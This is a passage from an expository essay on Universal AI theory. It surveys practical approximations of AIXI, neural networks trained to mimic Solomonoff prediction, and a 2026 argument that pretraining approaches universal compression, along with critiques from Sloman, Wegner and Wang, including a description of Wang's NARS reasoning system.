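The agent can therefore learn only environments in which the next response depends on a limited stretch of recent history. Veness and colleagues prove that if the environment's rules also never change, the squared prediction error per cycle shrinks towards zero. The total error can keep growing with the logarithm of time, whereas the total for Solomonoff's predictor stays below a fixed limit.

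### Sampled futures in place of all futures

One test task is a maze with four actions and 16 possible observations. An exhaustive search eight cycles ahead would have to consider 64^8, or about 280 trillion, sequences of actions and observations, even without counting the different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 500 futures instead.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method already used successfully in programs for the board game Go. In each simulation, it prefers actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. It draws the environment's response from the mixture of trees and adds it to an imagined history, which updates the predictions for the rest of the simulation. The agent's plans therefore take into account what it would have learned by then. Once a simulation leaves the part of the search tree built so far, the agent acts at random up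 to the planning horizon. As the number of simulations grows, the average total rewards approach the exact expectimax values.

### From mazes to Pacman

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks without telling it the rules. The table lists the resources it needed on a workstation of the time to play at or near the optimum.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
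|---|---|---|
| Find the rewarding cell in a row of four, without seeing where you are | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Find cheese in a maze where different places look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger: choose between two doors, one with gold and one with a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger: the same, but sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Find one corner of a 4 × 4 grid without seeing anything | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
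| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock, paper, scissors against a player with one bad habit | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards, against a perfect player | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever a comparison was possible. This was a success for a single unmodified design, although the settings for depth, horizon and exploration differed from task to task. The amount of experience it used is less impressive, since five million cycles is a lot of practice for a game with three cards.

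A harder test was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever lay in a straight line from it. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with experience and search time. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

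Veness and colleagues name two obstacles to going further, one of which is the restriction to suffix trees. Each cycle of Pacman, an action and a response, takes 26 bits, so a tree of depth 96 covers fewer than four cycles. A single camera image would not fit, and they say that expecting the agent to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic. Deeper trees would not solve this, because the agent needs experience of each extra branch before that branch's counts are useful.

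The other obstacle is exploration. AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward, but a planner that looks four cycles ahead cannot account for a benefit that arrives after a thousand. Veness and colleagues therefore made their agent, the best-known approximation of AIXI, take random actions, less often as time went on. Much of its exploration came from this ordinary rule of thumb. In Pacman, it still acted at random half the time after about 69,000 cycles.

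### Networks trained on random programs

Neural networks can learn from images, sound and text, and they need no hand-chosen family of trees. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues asked whether a network could learn Solomonoff's method of prediction from examples. They used meta-learning, which means training a network on many different tasks until it can learn a new one from the data it is given. Each task was to predict the output of a random program.

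This could work because the network is trained to minimise log loss. The loss is a penalty of −log2(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next, so the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. On average, it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. In the first section's example, Solomonoff's formula gave the next symbol a 2/3 probability of being a 0, because one 5-bit program outweighed two 7-bit ones. If coin tosses generate the training programs, two thirds of the training sequences with this opening continue with a 0, so the same prediction has the lowest average log loss, and the network learns it without measuring the length of any program.

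Real training data cannot include infinitely long programs, computations or outputs. Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They proved that the distribution of the data approaches the universal prior as such limits grow. They wrote the programs in a variant of BF, the eight-symbol language used in the Algorithmic IQ test.

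Most random programs do nothing of interest, so it helps to draw them from a distribution that favours more promising ones. In the language tested, this raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. The new distribution provably remains universal as long as every possible program text keeps some chance of appearing, because it is then equivalent to the universal prior on another reference machine.

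They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on about 64 million sequences. The networks included Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. There were three sources of data, and Grau-Moya and colleagues trained separate networks on each:

- *Random suffix trees.* Context tree weighting is the exact optimum for this source. The largest Transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close or matched it too, which suggests that the networks had learned to average over trees.
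- *Fifteen algorithmic tasks*, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin.
- *Random programs.* Larger networks again predicted better. Nobody can compute the ideal score here, so the comparison was with an upper limit on the ideal loss, calculated from shortened versions of the programs behind the data. All the networks beat it, without having seen the programs. But Grau-Moya and colleagues call this limit rather loose, so beating it leaves the distance from the ideal unknown.

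The networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on the other two sources, though the gain in accuracy was small on the algorithmic tasks. When the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the Transformers failed, while LSTMs did best on the suffix trees. Solomonoff's predictor gets better with more data, so a network that fails beyond its training length has learned something narrower, even if the two agree on short sequences.

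The convergence proof by Grau-Moya and colleagues assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and they do not claim that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's method.

### Letting the predictor do the planning

No matter how good a predictor is, it has to be turned into an agent. MC-AIXI-CTW does this by search. Two more recent idealised agents move most of this work into the predictor.

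Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour, just as it predicts the environment, instead of searching exhaustively through later choices as AIXI does. It refines its estimates of each action's value as it goes.

The two-button example illustrates the saving. Suppose the agent expects to press a button at random in cycle 2, for an average reward of 1/2 in any environment. Starting with A is then worth 9/13 + 1/2, or about 1.19, and starting with B is worth 4/13 + 1/2, or about 0.81. The agent presses A, as AIXI would, without working out the best second press for each possible result. Its estimate is too low, since the true value of starting with A is 21/13, or about 1.62. Over a longer life, its estimates would rise as it learned that it chooses better than at random.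 Under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's, though the agent still needs to explore enough to learn what its actions do.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* goes further and removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, applies universal induction to returns, the total reward that follows an action. It predicts the return for each possible action without predicting the observations along the way. Engineers have long used such "model-free" methods, including the Q-learning agents in the Algorithmic IQ test, but every earlier agent with an optimality proof for general environments had planned with a model. AIQI eventually comes within a small margin ε of the best possible behaviour if its initial hypotheses include the truth about its returns.

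This proviso is stronger than it may seem, because the return after an action depends on what the agent does next, so the truth about AIQI's returns depends partly on AIQI itself. Giving up the model also has a practical disadvantage. An agent with a good model can work out the value of an untried plan, whereas an agent that predicts only returns has to generalise from returns it has already seen.

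### The 2026 argument about pretraining

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised, combines these results into an argument about today's AI. Hutter and Shane Legg are among its authors. The report uses the Legg–Hutter measure informally, as a scale that runs from human-level AGI through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI at the top. It defines ASI as a system that outperforms large organisations of human experts at virtually everything. AIXI is therefore an upper bound on superintelligence, which can also be approached from below by extrapolating from current systems.

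Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It minimises log loss, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did. Log loss also measures compression, because a suitable code can store a symbol of probability p in about −log2(p) bits. A model that predicts a text better can therefore compress it into a smaller file. For this reason, the report treats pretraining on internet-scale data as an approximation of universal compression with limited resources, one that improves with scale. Since the newer versions of AIXI show that a predictor could perform most of an agent's functions, adding some planning to a pretrained model might take it a long way towards general intelligence.

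The steps of this argument have very different support.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No agent has a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI | Proved, but it follows from the definition of the score |
| A predictor with the lowest possible log loss on the output of random programs is Solomonoff's predictor | Proved, for unlimited data, unlimited network capacity and perfect training |
| Prediction can replace most of AIXI's planning | Proved, for idealised predictors and under further conditions |
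| Networks can match the exact optimum for suffix-tree data | Measured, for sequences of the training length |
| Larger models trained on more data predict better | Measured, and often close to a power law over the range tested |
| Pretraining on human text approximates universal compression | An interpretation |
| Current methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental obstacle | Conjecture |

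The link to the ideal is weakest for models trained on human text. A network with the lowest log loss reproduces the frequencies in its training data. In the Turing-machine experiments, those frequencies come from program lengths, so the result is a universal prior. On the internet, they come from what people have chosen to write. Grau-Moya and colleagues' proof allows for unusual frequencies only if every program has some chance of appearing, and no one has shown that web pages meet that condition. Grau-Moya and colleagues see the difference as an advantage for language models, because human text matches the tasks people care about much better than random programs do. That is a stronger reason to expect useful models than universal ones.

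*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) offers theoretical support from another direction. It considers networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the numbers a network learns. Engineers often add such a penalty to keep a network from fitting noise. The paper proves that, as tasks grow more complex, the best network under the penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best program would. The penalty would thus favour simple explanations even if the data did not come from random programs. But the theorem applies to the best possible weights, with a penalty adjusted to the task's complexity, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to find those weights.

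*From AGI to ASI* itself calls the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". It lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current models, and acknowledges that fundamental shortcomings may still appear.

### When a small average error hides a large one

Every real network falls a little short of the ideal predictor, and the argument from pretraining depends on a small shortfall doing little harm. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows mathematically that this holds on average but can fail badly in particular environments.

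Suppose an opening sequence has a probability of 2^-20, about one in a million, under the ideal mixture. Take a predictor that matches the ideal everywhere except after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 bits. Each of these poor predictions adds at most 1 bit of log loss, and the opening occurs in only about one in a million sequences, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits. No ordinary evaluation would detect this. But in an environment that always produces the opening, the predictor always goes on to guess at all 10,485 bits. If that environment has a weight of about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error would be on the order of 20 at most, while the approximate predictor's would be over 5,000.

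An excess loss of η bits can add an error of about η divided by the environment's weight. Under the universal prior this is η × 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity, and Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments allow errors this large. Averaged over environments by weight, however, the added error is less than η.

Li and Teng argue that their theorem helps to explain why models can score well on broad benchmarks but do poorly on rare tasks. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that trained networks have them, and a network is unlikely to fail in such a contrived way. The paper is also very recent, and Li and Teng say that they used AI tools to draft the proofs, which they then checked and revised. Still, the theorem limits what the argument about pretraining can establish, since a log loss close to the optimum guarantees little about performance in any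 one unusual environment.

Li and Teng also propose a remedy. If a designer devotes a share λ of the training data to an important family of tasks, the bound on the average error in that family depends on λ rather than on how rare the tasks originally were. Somebody then has to decide which tasks are important, much as an evaluator does when using Goertzel's measure of intelligence.

### Does a good predictor plan well?

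Veness and colleagues tested planning separately from learning. They kept the agent's learned model but replaced tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action, continues at random and compares the average results. This made little or no difference on seven of the eight small tasks, but on Extended Tiger the average reward per cycle fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

In that task, listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position with 85% reliability, but only while the agent is sitting down. The agent must then stand up before it can open a door. Finding the gold gives a reward of 30, and finding the tiger gives −100. Standing up is only worthwhile if the agent then chooses the right door, and in simulations that open doors at random, the losses from the tiger outweigh the gains from the gold. The agent averaged −0.97, almost what it would get by listening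 forever, even though its model contained the knowledge needed to win the gold.

In the same table, however, a crude planner was enough on seven of the eight tasks. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of modest tasks, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

Models trained on text learn mostly from records of what other people did, and *From AGI to ASI* notes that watching others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. For example, a record may show that people who carry umbrellas get wet more often, even though the umbrellas keep them drier. An agent that acts can test whether such a pattern is causal, but a passive predictor may have no way to tell.

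Planning can also magnify a predictor's mistakes. A planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to favour actions that the predictor overrates, and its choices may lead to situations that were rare in the training data. Li and Teng's theorems cover only passive prediction, and their reassuring result is an average over the training distribution, which an agent can leave by acting.

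The universal recipe would add explicit search and planning to the predictor. Developers now wrap language models in software that lets them plan and use tools, and they train the models further with reinforcement learning. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how far such software meets the ideal and how far the extra training teaches a model to plan implicitly.

### Blueprint or commentary?

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) called AIXI the gold standard that practical general-purpose programs should aim at, and claimed that it reduced the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones.

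MC-AIXI-CTW is the best evidence that the ideal can guide the design of a working agent. Veness and colleagues used Hutter's equation to determine which two parts the agent needed and how to connect them. For those parts they used existing algorithms, context tree weighting from data compression and a search method from work on planning and games, and they had to extend both to make them fit.

The case that Universal AI theory shaped language models is much weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues used existing network designs, and they suggested that language models might roughly approximate Solomonoff's method only after such models were in wide use. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the theory is not the main force behind modern AI, and that practical superintelligence may arrive before anyone unifies the theory with practice. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its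 own for building a combustion engine. The comparison favours the sceptics, since steam engines were in use for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them.

An older objection is that universality is the wrong target for a machine that has to work on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by universal AI, because a system that starts with knowledge of our world will do better here. *From AGI to ASI* replies that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be given the same training data as a trained model before the two are compared. Even then, the report accepts that a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of tests, and claims an advantage for AIXI only as the set grows broader. This defends the ideal as an upper bound, but it gives a car maker no reason to start from it.

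The theory makes one recommendation that engineers could test. Grau-Moya and colleagues propose adding data generated by universal Turing machines to the training sets of large models, and Li and Teng's theorems give reason to expect some benefit. Neither paper reports testing this on a large language model. If such a mixture improved a model more than the same amount of other synthetic data, the theory would have guided engineering, which so far it has explained only afterwards.

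## What does the model leave out about how a system works?

Hutter's model describes an agent by its policy, so two agents with the same policy get the same score however they work inside. That gives little help to a designer deciding which parts an agent needs and how to connect them. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, had raised this kind of objection before AIXI existed, against the broader idea that the Turing machine is the right starting point for a theory of intelligence.

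### One function, many machines

In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996) finds that the only well-defined meaning of "computation" is whatever a Turing machine, or something mathematically equivalent, can generate. He considers this too general to explain a mind, because many computations involve nothing mental and some are not even processes. For example, the adding machine in the first section turns 1011 into 1010, then 1000, then 1100, but that list is a mathematical object that exists whether or not any device runs through it.

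Sloman wants to combine computation with the idea of a machine, meaning a system whose parts have states that can vary independently and affect one another. Some of these states work like beliefs and others like desires. An architecture specifies what the parts are and how each affects the rest. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), he argues that we implicitly assume some architecture even when we use everyday concepts of mind.

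Suppose two delivery robots run different software. The first reads its sensors, plans its next move, sends a command to the wheels and only then reads its sensors again. The second has a planner and a separate obstacle detector that run at the same time, and the detector can stop the wheels at any moment. Given the same recorded sensor readings and all the time they need, the two programs might produce the same commands, which would make them equal as functions. But in a real corridor, the first robot hits a chair that rolls out while it is planning. The second robot's detector also still works if its planner crashes, whereas the first robot has no separate detector.

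*The Irrelevance of Turing machines to AI* (Sloman, 2003) sketches a much richer architecture for a human-like system. It has fast reactive processes, slower ones that plan and consider "what if" questions, and a third layer that monitors and manages the system's own thinking. An alarm system can interrupt, and a filter determines which new motives get attention. All these parts run at once.

In principle, one Turing machine could imitate the whole arrangement by working on each part in turn. Sloman accepts results of this kind, noting for example that a machine with one tape can do whatever a machine with many tapes can, though it takes more steps. The extra steps don't change what is computable, but they could easily affect whether the robot stops before it reaches the chair.

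Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, distinguishes ballistic from online control. Ballistic control allows no correction once an action has started, as with a thrown stone. Online control uses feedback to correct an action while it is happening, as when a person watches their hand while reaching for a cup. A Turing machine in its original form is ballistic because it gets its whole input before it starts running. According to Sloman, real computers grew out of two traditions, one of machines that automate physical processes and one of machines that do abstract operations such as arithmetic. The Turing machine belongs to the second, but much of what AI needs comes from the first.

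Sloman noticed that people who discuss AI without doing it often assume that it is based on Turing machines. Some of them, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, then use theorems about Turing machines to attack it. Sloman found hardly any mention of Turing machines in several popular AI textbooks, but this is weaker evidence against the assumption than it seems, since a textbook may not mention everything its subject depends on. His main argument still holds against anyone who thinks that calling the mind a computation explains how it works. He also sees no reason to believe that people or other animals have anything like the generality of a universal machine, so a theory of that generality may have little to do with them.

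The theorems still hold under this argument. Because no program can solve the halting problem, neither robot's software can solve it, however many processes it runs. AIXI also still scores highest on the Legg–Hutter scale, because every architecture produces some policy, provided that its actions arrive in time. But a designer cannot use AIXI's score to predict which of two architectures will come closer to it on a given computer.

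In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, better software around an unchanged language model, including a tool for editing part of a file, more than doubled the score on SWE-bench. Hutter's equation gives no reason to add such a tool, because an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need to save work.

### A world that waits

In Hutter's model, actions arrive in time by definition, because the agent and the environment each stand still while the other computes. *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, compares this to two machines in different universes that are linked only by messages. The agent cannot tell whether its latest observation took a second or a billion years to produce.

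Zimmermann and his colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Bonn, run the agent and the environment on the same clock. At every tick, each machine reads the other's last output, changes its state and produces a new output. An agent may spend many ticks on a hard calculation, but its output at each of those ticks still goes to the environment as an action. The researchers also replace Turing machines with Moore machines, which have a finite number of states and no tape. A Moore machine never stops turning one stream of symbols into another, and the number of its states is a simple measure of its complexity.

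A small example shows the effect of the clock. Suppose the environment presents one problem after another and gives a reward of 1 for every tick in which the correct answer is on display. A fast method finds the answer in one tick, and a slow method finds it in three. The table gives the reward for each problem, ignoring the one-tick delay in passing messages.

| Arrangement | Fast method | Slow method |
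|---|---|---|
| The world waits, with one payment per answer | 1 | 1 |
| Shared clock, each problem lasts 4 ticks | 3 | 1 |
| Shared clock, each problem lasts 3 ticks | 2 | 0 |

If the environment pauses while an agent computes, the agent gains nothing by replacing the slow method with the fast one. If the environment keeps running, the same change triples the agent's reward or lets it earn some reward instead of none. Zimmermann and colleagues use this difference to distinguish adaptation, which means finding a better action for the same situation, from self-improvement, which means finding the same action sooner. In Hutter's model, only adaptation can raise an agent's score.

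The environment must also produce something at every tick of the clock. A predictor can therefore discard any program that fails to do so, which avoids the halting problem that makes Solomonoff's predictor incomputable. Zimmermann and colleagues point to earlier work that outlines a computable form of universal prediction using this approach, and they conclude that some impossibility results depend heavily on details of the framework.

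The criticism applies to how Hutter scores agents, and a theorist can meet it while keeping Turing machines by giving each cycle a fixed number of steps and treating a late answer as "do nothing". Schmidhuber's Gödel machine already counts every step of computation as part of its single lifetime, and the definition of bounded optimality includes the speed of the hardware. AIXItl meets the criticism only partly, because the environment is still paused while it runs all its candidate programs.

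Zimmermann and colleagues also propose their own ideal, the Gödel agent, which is different from Gödel Agent, the self-rewriting program from an earlier section. They start with a family of agents and a family of environments. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in the family gets there. The Gödel agent is the one whose largest loss across the environments is smallest. The losses for the four policies in the two-button example are as follows.

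| Policy | Loss in q1 | Loss in q2 | Loss in q3 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then switch if unpaid | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A twice | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B first, then switch if unpaid | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A, then B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last policies tie. The calculation doesn't use program lengths, so it doesn't depend on a choice of reference machine, but a single environment can determine the result. If the family includes both of Hutter's worlds in which the first action leads to "heaven" or "hell", every deterministic policy has about the maximum possible loss in one of them, and the criterion can't distinguish good agents from bad ones. It is useful only if someone has first removed such traps from the family.

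In a first experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues generated 500 random environments with five states each. For each agent size from two to eight states, they drew 100,000 random agents, ran each one in every environment for 100 steps, and took its largest loss across the environments. The lowest of these losses fell as agents gained states, but each extra state helped less than the last. They call the result preliminary, and the shrinking benefit may be partly due to the sampling. With a fixed starting state, there are 65,536 possible two-state agents of the kind they used, so 100,000 draws cover most of them. There are about 10^48 eight-state agents, so the draws probably missed the best ones.

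Adding a clock answers only part of Sloman's objection, because Zimmermann and colleagues still describe agents purely from the outside. They write that a Gödel agent, seen this way, is just a "bit mixer", and that finding or using it doesn't require understanding how it reaches its decisions.

### Does interaction go beyond Turing machines?

Other critics have argued that a system which keeps receiving input is a different kind of thing from a Turing machine. *When Turing Meets Milner*, in ERCIM News, says that "a Turing machine cannot fly an airplane, but a computer can". The weather during a flight is uncertain at take-off, so the autopilot has to respond to each change as it comes.

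The American computer scientist Peter Wegner was the best-known advocate of this view. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, quote his 1998 complaint that the Turing machine gains mathematical convenience by leaving out independent events in the outside world. They also report that Wegner and his colleague Dina Goldin traced the machine's prestige to early computers, which took a stack of punched cards, ran without interruption and printed a result. Turing's model matched this process so well that textbooks adopted it as a model of all computing.

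The standard reply is to let the machine keep its memory between inputs. For example, a machine might receive one number at a time and output the running total. If it receives 3, 4 and 3, it outputs 3, 7 and 10. The input 3 produces two different outputs, so the output is a function of the whole input history but not of the latest number alone. A Turing machine that starts afresh each time could give the same outputs if someone wrote the full history on its tape, though it would have to redo the earlier additions.

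An autopilot's inputs are unknown at take-off and depend partly on what it does, yet each adjustment can still be a computable function of the readings so far. Hutter's chronological machines work this way, since each one keeps its work tape across all cycles and reads new input in every cycle. Wegner's criticism therefore holds for the textbook Turing machine but not for the pair of machines, agent and environment, in Hutter's model.

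Wegner and another colleague, Eberbach, later defended the case for new models of computation, and *Are There New Models of Computation* was published in reply. It notes that Turing's definition of computability stood out from the others of the 1930s because he described a mechanism that could carry out the procedure without a human.

Petters and Jung make a more careful claim. They list seven features that the textbook machine lacks, and they agree that none of them changes which functions are computable. What changes is expressive power, meaning which processes and structures a formalism can represent. They compare computable functions to bricks. All bricks may be equivalent for building purposes, but it does not follow that all houses are. Several of the seven features are already present in Hutter's model:

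| Feature | What it adds | In Hutter's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | input arrives while the system runs | yes, once per cycle, but nothing can interrupt the agent in between |
| Concurrency | several processes run at their own speeds | no, one machine waits while the other computes |
| Continuity | processes without an end, as in an operating system | yes, if the lifetime is endless |
| Real time | the duration of a calculation matters | no |
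| Richer input | sensors, endless streams, real numbers | streams yes, real numbers only after rounding |
| Indeterminacy | true randomness | yes, in the environment, if some program can compute the probabilities |
| Self-reflection | the system analyses its own processing | a policy may do this, but gets no credit for it |

Petters and Jung also borrow a distinction from the psychologists Schlesinger and Parisi between models that learn from a fixed set of examples and models whose outputs affect the inputs they receive next. They think the textbook Turing machine can't represent the second kind. Solomonoff's predictor is of the first kind and AIXI is of the second, so the move from the predictor to AIXI had already dealt with that gap.

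Sloman notes that theorems about the limits of Turing machines need not apply to a machine that an environment can change, if the environment is not equivalent to a Turing machine. For example, a machine that copies bits from a truly random source produces sequences that almost certainly no Turing machine would produce alone. Hutter's model allows for such a source, since it requires only that some program can compute the probabilities. But the extra ability comes from the environment and does not help the agent solve anything, because the bits carry no information about the problem.

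### A learner without an algorithm

Pei Wang of Temple University instead starts from the observation that a Turing machine solves a whole class of problems by a fixed procedure, while a learning system may later answer the same question differently. In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, Wang calls the usual way of using computers the "computational mode". A person defines a problem, such as sorting lists, and designs an algorithm that handles every case. The computer then waits for a list, runs the algorithm, reports the result and resets itself. Given [3, 2, 4, 1], it always returns [1, 2, 3, 4], however many other lists it has sorted.

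People outside mathematics usually have one particular problem to solve rather than a whole class of problems, and they work with whatever they happen to remember and the time they have. Wang, in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, bases his argument on a program that learns. For example, a spam filter that starts with no knowledge might let a message through on Monday, then block an identical message on Friday after the user has corrected its mistakes all week. The filter follows a fixed learning algorithm throughout. In Wang's terms, it has an algorithm for learning to solve the problem but not for solving it, because an algorithm for detecting spam would have to give identical messages the same answer.

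Penrose maintained that if a fixed procedure governs how an algorithm changes, the two together are just one bigger algorithm. Wang replies that an algorithm is always for some problem, with its own inputs and outputs, and that the bigger algorithm is for a different problem. Wang (2008), in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, accepts that people could still say the filter follows an algorithm each time, a different one on Monday and on Friday, but thinks the word would then be useless. Nobody could write down such an "algorithm" until the case was over, and the system might never repeat it.

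There is a stronger reply, which Wang himself accepts. Treat everything the filter ever receives as one long input and everything it ever does as one long output. A restarted filter with exactly the same experience would do exactly the same things, so over its whole life it computes a function. Wang therefore describes a learning system on three scales:

| Scale | Input | Output | Is it computation? |
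|---|---|---|---|
| One step | current memory | new memory | yes |
| One task | a question | the answers it gets | no |
| A whole life | all experience | all behaviour | yes |

He objects that people who say humans think without algorithms do not have the third scale in mind. Nobody has observed whether a person would behave differently if they lived the same life again.

Hutter's model works on the third scale, and AIXI passes Wang's test for not having an algorithm as easily as the spam filter does. In the two-button example, the ideal agent faces the same question of which button to press in each cycle. It answers A in the first cycle and, if A gives no reward, B in the second. Its policy is a single function of the history, but the question has no fixed answer. So the argument does not distinguish Wang's kind of system from Hutter's, and it gives no reason to think that Turing machines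 cannot model learning. It does refute the common inference that because a computer only follows algorithms, it can only solve problems for which someone has given it one. Wang uses similar reasoning against critics who rely on Gödel's theorem.

Wang goes too far, or at least invites misunderstanding, when he adds that such a system can solve problems that are not computable. He gives an example from the philosopher Kugel. To decide whether a Turing machine halts, a program first reports "no" and then runs the machine. If the machine ever halts, the program changes its report to "yes". Its last report is always correct, but a user who has seen only "no" can never be sure that it is the last. This property is limit computability, which Leike and Hutter established for a version of AIXI. The halting problem remains unsolvable in the ordinary sense, and Wang acknowledges that the meanings of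 "problem" and "solution" have changed.

Wang's more substantial disagreement with Hutter concerns resources. Wang thinks a theory of intelligence should begin with a system that has too little knowledge and too little time. AIXI also has too little knowledge of its environment, but it has every computable hypothesis available from the start and can evaluate them all before its next move. This difference remains even if a system's whole life is described as a single input.

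### How NARS works with too little

Wang designed his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) to work under three restrictions. Its processing and storage capacity is fixed, every task comes with some time pressure, and the user may enter any statement or question in the system's formal language at any time, including statements that contradict earlier ones.

Because new evidence can always arrive, NARS treats no statement as certain. It attaches two numbers to each belief. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the confidence reflects how much evidence there is. With n pieces of evidence, the confidence is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If a statement has held in 3 of 4 tests, its frequency is 0.75 and its confidence is 4/5, or 0.80. After four more successful tests, the frequency rises to 0.875 and the confidence to about 0.89.

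The inference rules combine two statements that share a term. Suppose NARS has the belief that a dove is a kind of bird, and a user asks whether a dove is a kind of animal. Since both contain "dove", the system can combine them into a new question, whether a bird is a kind of animal. If it finds a belief that answers this, it can combine the two beliefs to answer the user. NARS stores everything that shares a term in one place, called a concept, so it only has to look there for statements to combine.

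Even one concept may contain more than the system has time to consider. NARS therefore keeps its concepts, and the tasks and beliefs in each of them, in containers that Wang calls bags. Each item in a bag has a priority between 0 and 1. The system draws items at random, and an item with twice the priority of another is twice as likely to come out. When a bag is full, a new item pushes out the one with the lowest priority. NARS repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

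1. Move new tasks from the input buffer into the concepts for their terms.
2. Draw a concept, then draw one task and one belief from it.
3. Apply the inference rules that fit this pair.
4. Put the conclusions in the buffer as new tasks, and report any conclusion that is the best answer so far to a user's question.
5. Adjust the priorities of the concept, the task and the belief, and put them back.

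Each cycle takes roughly the same time however full the bags are. A belief that helps answer a question gains priority, so the system is more likely to use it again. A question that has a good answer loses priority but usually stays active in case a better one turns up.

Priorities also fade with time, at a rate set by a second number, the durability. If a task starts with priority u and durability d, its priority after t units of time is u × d^t. Adding this up over all future time gives the total share of processing that the task can expect:

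```
T = −u / ln d
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is negative for any d between 0 and 1, so T is positive.

| Priority u | Durability d | Expected share T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

The first two tasks start at the same speed, but the first gets more than six times as much attention in total. The second task's share of attention would suit a question that needs a quick answer and soon stops mattering. The third task starts at half the speed of the second, overtakes it after a little more than one unit of time and ends up with about three times as much attention in total.

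These are relative units, so a share of 7.6 means many steps when NARS is idle and few when it is busy. The formula also assumes that the durability stays constant and that the task is never pushed out of its bag, but NARS revises both numbers every time it works on a task. T is therefore only a task's expected share when it arrives. Its actual share depends on the competing tasks and on what the system finds.

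Because NARS shares time this way, it may drop a question before finding any answer because other tasks had higher priority. It may also keep working on a subquestion after dropping the question that led to it, so after a while it is working on tasks only distantly related to anything its user asked. Wang defends continuing with the subquestion by arguing that the system is meant to adapt to its environment, and that the answer may be useful when similar questions come up.

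Levin search sets its candidates' speeds by program length and never changes them in response to partial results, which is why Levin could prove a limit on the total time. NARS changes its speeds after every step, so it can quickly follow up a promising line of reasoning, but Wang offers no guarantee about how good an answer will be or when it will come. He does promise that no single problem can paralyse the system, because a task that makes no progress gradually loses its share of processing time.

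Wang also claims that the design scales. Many AI programs work well with a small store of knowledge but fail with a large one because they try to check everything, which NARS never does. However, the number of steps needed for a useful answer might still grow with the store of knowledge, even though the length of each step does not. Suppose that only one of 10,000 beliefs in a concept settles a question and that all have the same priority. NARS would draw that belief once in 10,000 attempts on average. Whether the design scales therefore depends on whether experience has given the right beliefs a high priority, and that cannot be established from the design alone.

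By 2008, Wang could point to working examples on the project's website. He says that the same few inference rules let NARS predict events, explain them, generalise from them, plan a series of actions, learn skills and choose between alternatives. A working example shows that the system can produce a plan, but not how often the plan is good or whether a different design would have found it sooner. Wang acknowledges that working case by case makes the system more flexible but less predictable, repeatable and reliable, so he recommends an ordinary algorithm whenever one is known and the system has the resources to run it.

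In principle, one could compare NARS with other agents on the Legg–Hutter measure, because NARS also follows a policy over its whole life. One would only have to translate rewards into the goals that NARS pursues. The Algorithmic IQ test makes a similar comparison on a small scale, but it gives each agent unlimited time for every action, so it would not test what Wang designed NARS to do. Such a test would have to run all agents on the same hardware and give them new questions, some of a kind that no designer had planned for, faster than any agent could finish the old ones.

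## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models?

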